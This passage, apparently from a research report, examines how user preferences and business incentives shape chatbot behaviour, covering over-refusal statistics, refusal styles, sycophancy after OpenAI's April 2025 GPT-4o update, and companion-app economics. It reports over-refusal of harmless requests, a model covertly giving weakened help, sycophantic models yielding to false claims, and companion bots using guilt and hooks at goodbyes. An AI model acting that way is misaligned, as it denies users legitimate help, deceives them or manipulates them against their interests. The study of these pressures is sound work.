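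Such corrections can go too far. Several newer reward models were trained on data meant to remove a preference for long answers, and some then chose a short wrong answer over a long right one. Carelessly correcting a preference for confident answers might similarly produce a chatbot that hedges even when it is right.

### When people find out who was right

Votes come from a single exchange, but people who use an assistant every day eventually discover some of its mistakes. Zhou and colleagues imitated this repeated use with a game about obscure capital cities. An assistant named Marvin answered 50 questions, and after each answer the player either relied on it or chose to look it up. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking it up. They learned the result every time.

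Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. A player who always relied on him, or who always looked things up, would end with zero points. In the calibrated version, Marvin sounded certain when he was right and unsure when he was wrong, so a player who followed these cues could earn 25 points. Nearly everyone learned to follow them. After 20 rounds, players relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the uncertain ones.

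In another version, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds and was calibrated after that. Players made the right choice 76% of the time in the early rounds and 86% in the later ones. When he was instead wrongly unsure five times, they made the right choice 66% of the time early on and 98% later, so false confidence did more lasting damage than unnecessary hedging. If that damage led users to switch assistants, repeated use would give developers a reason to avoid overconfidence that a single vote does not.

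The players couldn't switch, however, and nobody asked them which Marvin they would rather keep. Each version had only 25 players, and the researchers had dropped the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude people who weren't trying. The players also used one unchanging assistant and got immediate feedback. When Erlei and colleagues changed the pool of AI systems after every decision, people learned only slightly. Real use probably falls between the two, since people keep the same assistant for months but often never learn whether an answer was right.

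Users should find a calibrated assistant more attractive when they get feedback and have something at stake, because its warnings are then useful to them. These experiments show that people can use such warnings, but not that they would vote for them or pay for them.

### Vague hedges and useful ones

Much of the evidence that people penalize hedging concerns hedges that carry little information. Fein and colleagues put the same phrase before right and wrong answers. A person who saw "I'm not entirely sure" before every reply would be sensible to ignore it, and might prefer an assistant that left it out.

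A hedge is useful when it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones, as it did with the calibrated Marvin. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Participants then became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But a hedge helps most when the reader can check another source. Participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because they rarely knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

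Users might also welcome a hedge that identifies the doubtful part of an answer. "The museum opens at nine, but I couldn't confirm its holiday hours" answers the question and tells the reader what to check, while "I may be wrong about the museum's hours" casts doubt on the whole answer. None of the experiments above compared these two hedges with each other and with a plain answer. Such a comparison would show whether voters dislike uncertainty itself or only uninformative warnings.

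More detailed uncertainty cues don't necessarily help people. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty cues for single tokens (words or parts of words), for relations within an answer, and for the answer as a whole. Token-level cues made people agree with the AI more without making them better at detecting its errors. Relation-level cues led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the AI's account of its uncertainty instead. Both relation-level and whole-answer cues made people less confident in their own final answers.

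Precise-looking statements of uncertainty may therefore win trust just as irrelevant citations do. A developer could gain votes by adding confidence markers whether or not they matched the model's accuracy, and a voter who saw only one answer could not tell whether they did.

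## How users respond to refusals and over-refusals

Voters punish a refusal far more than a hedge, which makes an answer look weaker but still gives them one. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) measured the penalty for refusing in 49,938 single-question contests from Chatbot Arena. Pasch labeled 3,500 answers by hand, trained a classifier on most of them and ran it on the whole dataset. The classifier was right on 88% of the labeled answers he had held back for testing.

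Pasch sorted refusals by the reason the model gave. In an ethical refusal, the model cites safety, law or propriety. In a technical refusal, it cites a missing ability or missing information, such as today's gold price. This category is therefore close to abstention. In a disclaimer, the model raises one of these concerns but still attempts the task.

| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
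|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Only 2.7% of the answers were ethical refusals, so they lower a typical model's rating only modestly. Excluding ties, these refusals won about 14% of their contests. A model that refused in 2.7% of its contests and won half of the others would lose about 7 Elo points. If it refused in 10% of them, it would lose about 25.

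Voters were slightly more forgiving when the request was plainly bad. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for categories such as hate and violence, flagged 30% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal. Refusals won 11% of the contests on these prompts and 7% on the others, which included light jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The difference may not reflect approval, because the rival model was probably also more likely to refuse a flagged prompt, and a refusal does better against another refusal than against an answer.

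Language models judge ethical refusals more favorably than human voters do. In the same contests, ethical refusals won 31% of the time when GPT-4o was the judge and 27% when Llama 3 70B was. These rates are higher than with human voters partly because the models seldom declare a tie, so the ratio of wins to losses is a fairer comparison. For ethical refusals, that ratio was 0.16 with human voters, 0.62 with GPT-4o and 0.46 with Llama. For technical refusals, the three ratios were much closer (0.35, 0.45 and 0.37). A developer who uses AI judges in place of people will therefore underestimate how much users dislike ethical refusals in particular.

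### Whether people leave after a refusal

Voters give up nothing by voting, so their votes are weak evidence of whether a refusal loses a customer. Chat logs are better evidence, but simply comparing users who were refused with users who were answered would overstate the effect of refusals, because people who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the model does.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoided this problem by using the randomness in chatbots' responses, which means the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and grant it in another. For example, two people sent the open model Vicuna-13b the same request for a violent speech in the style of a gangster. The model refused one, who left, and answered the other, who wrote again. Kireyev compared many such cases in public logs, adjusting for the wording of the request and its score on OpenAI's moderation tool.

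The logs gave 13 precise estimates, each for one model in one set of conversations. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The adjustment changed the estimates substantially for some models. With Koala-13b, refused users were 21 points less likely to continue, but the adjusted effect of the refusal was only about 3 points and could not be distinguished from zero.

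The effect was largest, at 17.4 points, for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. It fell to 13.4 points for the November 2023 version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version. OpenAI may have improved how it worded or targeted refusals, or the users may have changed.

A user who sends another message isn't necessarily satisfied. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78% of the follow-ups that contained any text repeated or escalated the refused request. Users may also leave because they got a good answer. The logs also don't record who came back the next day or canceled a subscription. They come from free research sites whose users include many enthusiasts and testers, and Kireyev warns against applying the size of the effects to consumer products.

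Some of those who leave will ask another model. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used votes from the same site to estimate how moderation affects market shares. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more, which let weaker open models compete for risky requests. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, the proprietary ones could gain share. A developer that refuses requests other models accept may therefore lose the user without preventing the harm.

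### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It stops 990 harmful requests and 49,995 harmless ones, so about 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the filter could wrongly block only about one harmless request in 10,000, rather than one in 200.

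Most of the mistakes customers experience are over-refusals because harmful requests are so rare. Mistaken blocks annoy tens of thousands of people, while the users whose ten harmful requests get through are satisfied. Pasch's data are consistent with this, since the moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds. The tool misses some harmful requests, though, so not all of those refusals were mistakes.

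Now suppose the developer could catch 999 of the harmful requests by raising the rate of wrongful blocks from 0.5% to 1%. That would block nine more harmful requests and 49,995 more harmless ones, or about 5,555 harmless requests for each harmful one. The change would be a very bad trade if the nine requests were for insulting limericks, but it could be well worth making if one of them would have helped somebody make a biological weapon. In that case, customers would bear the inconvenience, while most of the benefit would go to other people.

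XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2024) tests for over-refusal with 250 safe prompts, many of which use alarming words in an innocent sense, and includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench (Cui and colleagues, 2025) has about 80,000 prompts that look harmful but aren't. It also includes toxic prompts, and models that refused more of those generally refused more of the harmless ones too. The safe prompts in both tests are deliberately difficult, so a model that wrongly refuses 10% of them will wrongly refuse far fewer than 10% of ordinary requests.

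### Softer ways to refuse

If some refusals are unavoidable, their form may still matter. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people in the United States each rate eight chatbot replies. They compared five styles:

- a direct refusal, such as "I can't answer that";
- a refusal with reasons;
- a refusal that offers related, safer help;
- partial compliance, which gives general information without usable details and without any statement that the model is holding back;
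- full compliance.

Zheng and colleagues gave each participant a role to play, which let them separate the effect of the user's motive from the effect of the reply. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes played either a humorist compiling a coffee table book or someone who wanted to rework the jokes into insults.

Participants liked full compliance best, whatever their assigned motive. Partial compliance came second, lowering ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again by less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Motive by itself explained almost none of the variation in ratings, but participants reacted worse to a refusal when playing a malicious user than when playing an innocent one. A developer that refused only malicious users would therefore still get lower ratings from them.

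The participants had no real use for the information, so they lost nothing when a reply was vague. Someone who needs to know a drug dose might find a vague reply more irritating than a plain refusal. Each exchange was also a single prompt and reply written in advance, so participants couldn't press the chatbot for details and discover that it was withholding them.

Zheng and colleagues found that nine current models seldom used partial compliance. Five reward models and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, often ranked it as the worst kind of refusal. Several ranked direct refusals first when the user's motive was malicious. A chatbot trained on those scores would learn the refusals that people liked least.

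But partial compliance, as Zheng and colleagues define it, conflicts with honesty. The reply is deliberately vague but appears cooperative, so users may like it partly because they don't realize the model is holding back. A model could instead give the same general information and say that it has left out the details. Pasch's results suggest that voters would tolerate this, since ethical disclaimers won 27% of their contests against ordinary answers, while ethical refusals won only 4%. However, those disclaimers usually came with a real attempt at the task, so an openly incomplete answer would probably win less often than they did.

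OpenAI adopted something close to the open version in August 2025, when it introduced "safe completions" with GPT-5. Earlier training had taught models to judge whether a request was harmful and then either answer fully or refuse. The new training focuses on whether the answer is safe. The model should be as helpful as it can within the safety rules, and if it refuses, it should explain why and offer safe alternatives. For example, if a user asks how much energy it takes to light a firework, the model can explain the general principles and omit exact specifications.

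In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) independently tested whether GPT-5 refused less by asking models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social topics. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost all of them. Repeating encyclopedia text is a much easier case than a request for dangerous chemistry, so the test doesn't show how well safe completions handle hard cases.

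### Developers' retreats from over-refusal

Anthropic made its models less restrictive before OpenAI did. Users of Claude 2.1, released in November 2023, complained that it refused harmless requests. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it advertised fewer unnecessary refusals as an improvement.

In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after it drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era and declined some requests for pictures of white people. Google admitted that the model had become more cautious than intended. It began restoring the feature that August, starting with paying customers. Much of the anger was about the inaccurate pictures, so this episode is weaker evidence of how users respond to refusals than the Claude episode.

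Developers evidently expect over-refusal to lose them business, although there are no figures on customers lost in any of these episodes. They also moderate some users more strictly than others. *Dual Standards* (2026) tested sensitive statements on ChatGPT and Gemini and found stricter moderation on the consumer websites than in the versions that programmers build into their own software.

### Claude Fable 5 and its hidden limits

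Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that passed many biology and cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and notified the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Fable 5 itself answered requests about building cutting-edge AI systems, but gave deliberately weakened help without telling the user.

Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 3,000 of the 10 million requests in the example above. Researchers and developers objected within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the practice "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologized and announced that it would make the limits visible.

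Anthropic's developer account, quoted by the blogger Willison, explained why the company had first hidden the filter. Users can probe a visible filter for weak points, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. When Anthropic made the filters visible, it gave up some precision and warned users to expect more wrongful blocks while it refined them. Critics also objected to the restriction itself, partly because Anthropic could still use the full model for its own research, so we can't tell from the backlash how much of the anger was about secrecy.

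*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the visible filters also caused trouble when outside firms tested the model. On about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, Opus 4.8 answered instead. Vals AI saw refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, and published one set of scores that counted each refusal as a failure. A buyer comparing models on those scores would have mistaken the safeguards for a lack of ability.

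According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. In Anthropic's own tests, an August update cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. In the base-rate example, cutting wrongful blocks by 85% would leave about 7,500 and raise the harmful share of blocked requests from 2% to 12%.

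Even after the update, Anthropic's help page advised against using Fable 5 for professional biology research. The company has since introduced a program that gives verified life scientists looser safeguards on some of its other models. If harmful requests are rarer among verified scientists, a looser filter will let fewer of those requests through in this group than it would among users in general, and the people with the most reason to complain will be blocked less often.

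The public evidence about Fable 5 shows that users complained, but not that they cancelled. Goldman also quoted the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who wrote that the model outperformed basically every other public model he had used "by a considerable margin". Customers may well tolerate a filter they dislike if the rest of the product is good enough. There seem to be no published figures on how customers responded to the cybersecurity restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra either.

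Users seem most willing to accept a refusal when the request was plainly harmful, the model openly withholds information, and they still get something useful. The evidence for each condition comes from a different setting, and nobody has tested them together. Researchers could easily do so by giving people openly incomplete answers to their own questions and seeing whether they come back.

### The penalty for refusing too little

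The Grok scandal of January 2026 shows what can happen when a model complies too readily. Users of X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, into sexualized images. Grok did so, often in public replies.

Governments reacted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British media regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but both apps stayed available.

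One of the company's first measures was to limit image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this made the creation of unlawful images a premium service. X later said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

Nobody seems to have isolated the scandal's effect on Grok's use. Download counts couldn't isolate it, because the publicity may have attracted curious users while driving others away. The governments of Indonesia and Malaysia cut off access for a time, but that doesn't show how users themselves responded.

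The people a refusal protects are rarely the model's users, so they seldom influence how the market responds to it. The intended victim of a fraudulent email never learns that a model refused to write it, and if the model complies, the victim can't cancel the sender's subscription. The women in the Grok pictures could see what had happened, and some of them used X, but their best hope was to get a regulator, a court or an app store to act.

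Buyers sometimes want the model to refuse other people, which gives them a reason to pay for refusals that the person typing would vote against. A parent who pays for a teenager's account may want the model to decline certain requests, and a bank with a chatbot on its website doesn't want strangers to coax it into writing something obscene under the bank's name.

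## Flattery in general-purpose assistants

Unlike a refusal, which annoys the user immediately, flattery pleases the user at first and any harm comes later. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) gave the first broad evidence that the preference votes developers collect can favor agreement. An answer that agreed with the user could win even if it was no more truthful than the alternative. A voter who believes something false will naturally think an answer that repeats it is correct.

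Sharma and colleagues also built tests of sycophancy, and newer models still do badly on some of them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) ran one of these tests on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked it for feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a statement that the user really liked the piece. Excluding ties, an automated judge found the feedback more positive with that statement in 95% of comparisons. The figure would have been about 50% if the user's opinion had made no difference.

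### Whether people prefer agreement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute posted to a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

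Participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher. An earlier version of the work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), covered two of the experiments and reported a 9% increase in both. In those two experiments, participants also rated their likelihood of using the model again for similar questions 13% higher. In the live chats, the differences were about half a point for quality and 0.6 points for reuse on seven-point scales.

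However, Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with an unusually harsh alternative. In the live chats, they told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Nobody had established who was at fault in these conflicts, so the second version probably condemned some people unfairly. There was no neutral version.

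In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three versions of GPT-4o. One agreed with the user, one offered several perspectives without taking a side, and one questioned the user's views. The versions were unlabeled and came in random order. 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic version as the one they would most want to continue talking to, compared with the third expected by chance.

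Those who chose the most flattering version tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging version were more likely to call its advice the most objective. The other 45.4% preferred one of the less flattering versions. They would be a large customer base for a franker assistant if they could identify one.

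### How much flattery people want

Naveed and Fain tested whether more flattery brings more approval. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, including one about a four-day workweek, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They gave the default version no special instructions and told the "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. They told a third version to be mildly sycophantic and a fourth to be strongly sycophantic.

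Naveed and Fain also tested each version on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers, with a simulated user who kept arguing for a wrong answer. The table shows each version's final accuracy on TruthfulQA and participants' ratings from the policy discussions. The ratings are on five-point scales and adjusted for differences between participants.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
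|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The default version got clearly better ratings than the objective one, and participants trusted it more. But the sycophantic versions did no better than the default, even though the strongly sycophantic one gave in to almost any pressure. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The default may also have already given participants as much agreement as they wanted. On one benchmark, it sided with the user's stated view 72% of the time, when 50% would be neutral.

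Participants never saw the benchmark questions, so these results don't show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. The objective version may also have disagreed unpleasantly, and Naveed and Fain couldn't separate the effect of its tone from the effect of its disagreement. Cheng and colleagues varied the two separately in one experiment. Taking the user's side raised the ratings, while a warm, human-like tone made little difference. People therefore seem to like agreement itself, although they might still prefer tactful disagreement to blunt disagreement.

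The participants' behavior differed less than their ratings. They had slightly more exchanges per discussion with the objective version (3.57) than with the strongly sycophantic one (3.28), but the difference could easily have been chance. In a second experiment, 198 people used the four versions for feedback on emails they had written, and the final emails did not differ detectably in quality. For a simple task like this, a customer who cared only about results would have had no reason to pay more for the objective version.

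### Harms that users don't trace to the model

Flattery had clearer effects when people asked about their own conduct. In the live chats, participants who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Cheng and colleagues also analyzed messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of the messages included an apology or admission of fault after a non-sycophantic reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. The harshness of the non-sycophantic replies may have exaggerated these differences too.

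Participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair", and Cheng and colleagues found such descriptions about equally common for both versions in the earlier work. Customers are unlikely to leave a biased adviser if they think it is neutral. Some of the harm also falls on the person who never gets an apology, who may not use the product at all.

Ibrahim and colleagues studied longer use in a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Three groups used a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and a fourth used none. Each person with an AI had 12 conversations with it, mostly about possibly unwise actions such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People felt more understood by the sycophantic version from the start, and this feeling grew faster than it did with the neutral version, although neither version had access to earlier conversations.

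By the end, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. People in the sycophantic group were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70), although they spent about as much time with other people. They did not feel better understood by others or become more intellectually humble.

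These effects are small, and three weeks is a short time, but users did not tire of the flattery in that period. Users who find an evening with friends a little less satisfying are also unlikely to blame a chatbot.

### How approval reaches the model

Because users like agreement, developers can unintentionally train their next model to be more agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal responses. The model then answers many prompts, and several reward signals score the answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely.

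OpenAI decides how much weight each reward signal gets in ChatGPT's training. In the April 2025 update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how a new signal can reverse the result. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the users' ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the total scores are:

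- frank answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w
- flattering answer: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

The frank answer scores higher overall as long as w is below about 0.29. Above that, training favors the flattering answer, even though the frank one still scores higher on the main signal. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants a flattering assistant.

User approval can also influence which model a company releases. OpenAI runs A/B tests on promising candidates, comparing users' ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they use the product. Even if training favored frankness and flattery equally, a company that released whichever candidate scored best on these measures could still end up with the most flattering one.

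### The April 2025 update

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported on the decision in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, for which the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had narrowed many versions of the update to a handful and tested them on some users. One version, known internally as HH, did best. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

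The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH, in what the company calls a "vibe check", and a member of the team told the paper that it felt off. It was too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going. OpenAI similarly reported that the model did well on standard tests, but that none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy and some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. The company released it anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

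The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising everything. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In its second, it called the release the wrong decision and committed to blocking future launches over issues such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests looked good.

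The rollback removed only the most conspicuous flattery. OpenAI returned to its March version, known as GG, to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. But GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that chief executive Sam Altman had said were too sycophantic. A customer who wanted better coding from ChatGPT's default model therefore also got GG's flattery.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also reported that the newspaper had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine people were hospitalized and three died. Such cases can't show how often flattery contributed to a crisis, but they were far more serious than the business advice that people had ridiculed.

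### The protest over losing GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and more willing to push back against delusions. This time users complained that the new model was too cold. A Reddit post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* got 10,000 upvotes. Its writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, some users announced they had canceled their subscriptions.

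Altman soon promised on Reddit to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan, and to watch how much they used it. Willison recorded that it was available again to all paying users by August 12. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that Altman considered the launch botched.

Users were upset about more than losing flattery. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o and several other models without notice, which disrupted people's routines, and users also complained about limits on how much they could use the new model. People can value warmth without wanting unearned praise. Some users wanted GPT-4o back, but the protest doesn't show how many would have accepted an equally warm but more honest model.

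OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, though software developers could still use it (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). When it announced the plan, OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Some of them protested again, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributed partly to the newer model's colder personality.

The 0.1% figure makes the demand for GPT-4o look smaller than it was. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.1% could still have meant several hundred thousand people. Since August, GPT-4o had been available only to paying users, who had to select it themselves. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users.

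OpenAI had also changed the alternatives to GPT-4o. It said feedback from users who liked GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Many people may have left GPT-4o because they could now get a similar manner from a more capable model, so the low figure is poor evidence that users no longer liked being agreed with.

### Ridicule and measured preference

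Public ridicule made OpenAI withdraw HH within days, which shows that excessive flattery can damage a general-purpose assistant's reputation. But HH's failures were unusually easy to ridicule, because anyone could see that its praise for a soggy cereal cafe was absurd. Ridicule is less likely when an assistant takes a user's side in a family quarrel, because the reply looks reasonable to the user and nobody else sees it.

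HH had nevertheless done well with the people who tried it before release. Perhaps they enjoyed praise in private that looked foolish when others posted it online, or perhaps the complaints came from a vocal minority. The episode shows that bad publicity can restrain a developer, but OpenAI withdrew HH too quickly for anyone outside the company to learn whether flattery would have driven users away.

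The measured preferences mostly favored milder flattery. People in the experiments rated agreeable versions more highly and chose them more often, though Naveed and Fain found no further gain beyond the default. In August, OpenAI restored GPT-4o after its users protested. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Managers saw the less validating model as a commercial problem, but slower growth may have had other causes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI was also facing severe competition.

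A developer responding to both pressures would aim for an assistant agreeable enough that people come back, but not so agreeable that they post its answers as jokes. This would remove the most obvious flattery but leave the kind that users mistake for objectivity.

### Intended and actual return

The 13% increase in intended reuse is the difference between average answers to a question asked after a single reply or conversation, not a 13% increase in the number of people who would return. The participants were paid, did not have to choose between subscriptions, and were considering only similar personal questions. A customer who mainly uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets might enjoy the flattery and still leave for a model that is better at formulas. Another might stay with a frank assistant to avoid moving years of saved conversations.

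The A/B test of HH is better evidence because it recorded whether people came back. But the published accounts omit the size of the increase and the length of the test. Besides being more flattering than the existing model, HH included changes to memory and fresher information, so users may have returned for those improvements.

OpenAI or one of its competitors could settle much of this by running an A/B test that changed only how readily the model agrees, and counting cancellations over several months. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues gives only a weak hint of what such a test might find, because participants were paid to finish and might not have kept a subscription. About 84% of the people assigned to an AI completed all 12 sessions. They rated the sycophantic version more highly, but dropout did not differ significantly between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions.

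## Companion chatbots and paid attachment

Companion apps offer an artificial friend, romantic partner or fictional character. The conversation is the product, so purchases are better evidence of how people want a model to treat them than subscriptions to a general-purpose assistant are. Character.AI and Chai offer a wide choice of characters, while Replika gives each user a single companion. xAI has also added companions to its Grok app, including an anime-style character named Ani.

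### How the apps make money

A flat subscription rewards a developer for getting users to start and keep paying, but someone who chats for three hours a day brings in no more than someone who chats for ten minutes. Advertising rewards longer sessions because they have room for more ads. In-app purchases bring in money when a user badly wants something extra. Developers therefore track session length, return rate (how many users come back) and paid conversion (how many start paying), and the most important measure depends on how the app makes money.

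Every reply also costs money to generate, so Character.AI's costs rise directly with engagement, according to *Incumbents Bundle Character Chat* by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. If a free user's messages each bring in less advertising revenue than they cost in computing, longer conversations lose money unless they lead to a subscription. According to Sacra's *Character.AI*, they often do, because heavy users run into the limits of the free version.

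Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and its chief executive's sworn declaration gives unusually detailed figures for this business. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reported that the app had about 12 million monthly users and that active users spent about 120 minutes a day on it. In August 2026 the company took in $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from ads, but was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The Ukrainian site Finance.ua's *Первый громкий крах ИИ-стартапа* put August revenue at about 44 cents per user and computing costs at 58 cents. Ads brought in about 21 cents per user, far less than the computing costs.

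Subscribers were much more valuable. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* gives the price as $10 a month, which implies about 280,000 subscribers, or roughly 2% of users. Before app-store fees, each subscription covered the average computing cost of 17 people. Everyone else used the service for two hours a day, mostly at a loss to the company, which depended on the small group who were attached enough, or impatient enough with the free version, to pay.

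Character.AI's rival Chai may be doing better. Chai AI (2026) claimed that its annual recurring revenue had passed $80 million by the end of March, compared with Character.AI's annualized revenue of about $64 million in August. An earlier press release, Chai Research's *CHAI AI Dominates Social AI Vertical with 3X Growth* (2026), credited new features with deepening "user engagement and retention". But Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* attributes Chai's revenue partly to smaller models that are cheaper to run. It also reports that Replika has far fewer users than Character.AI but earns more from each. Neither Replika nor xAI seems to have published current user or revenue figures for its companions.

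### Manipulative goodbyes

If a developer were pursuing engagement at users' expense, it might show in how its chatbot responds when users try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then send a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each app and labeled the reply to the goodbye manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss or refused to let the user go.

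The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, gave none. It focuses on wellness, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium add-ons at the time, so it had less to gain from keeping users.

The audit can't show that anyone designed these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose from popular characters, some of which may have been possessive because their creators wrote them that way.

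De Freitas and his co-authors then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion named Jessie, said goodbye and got one of six replies. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 adults read a single goodbye exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
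|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
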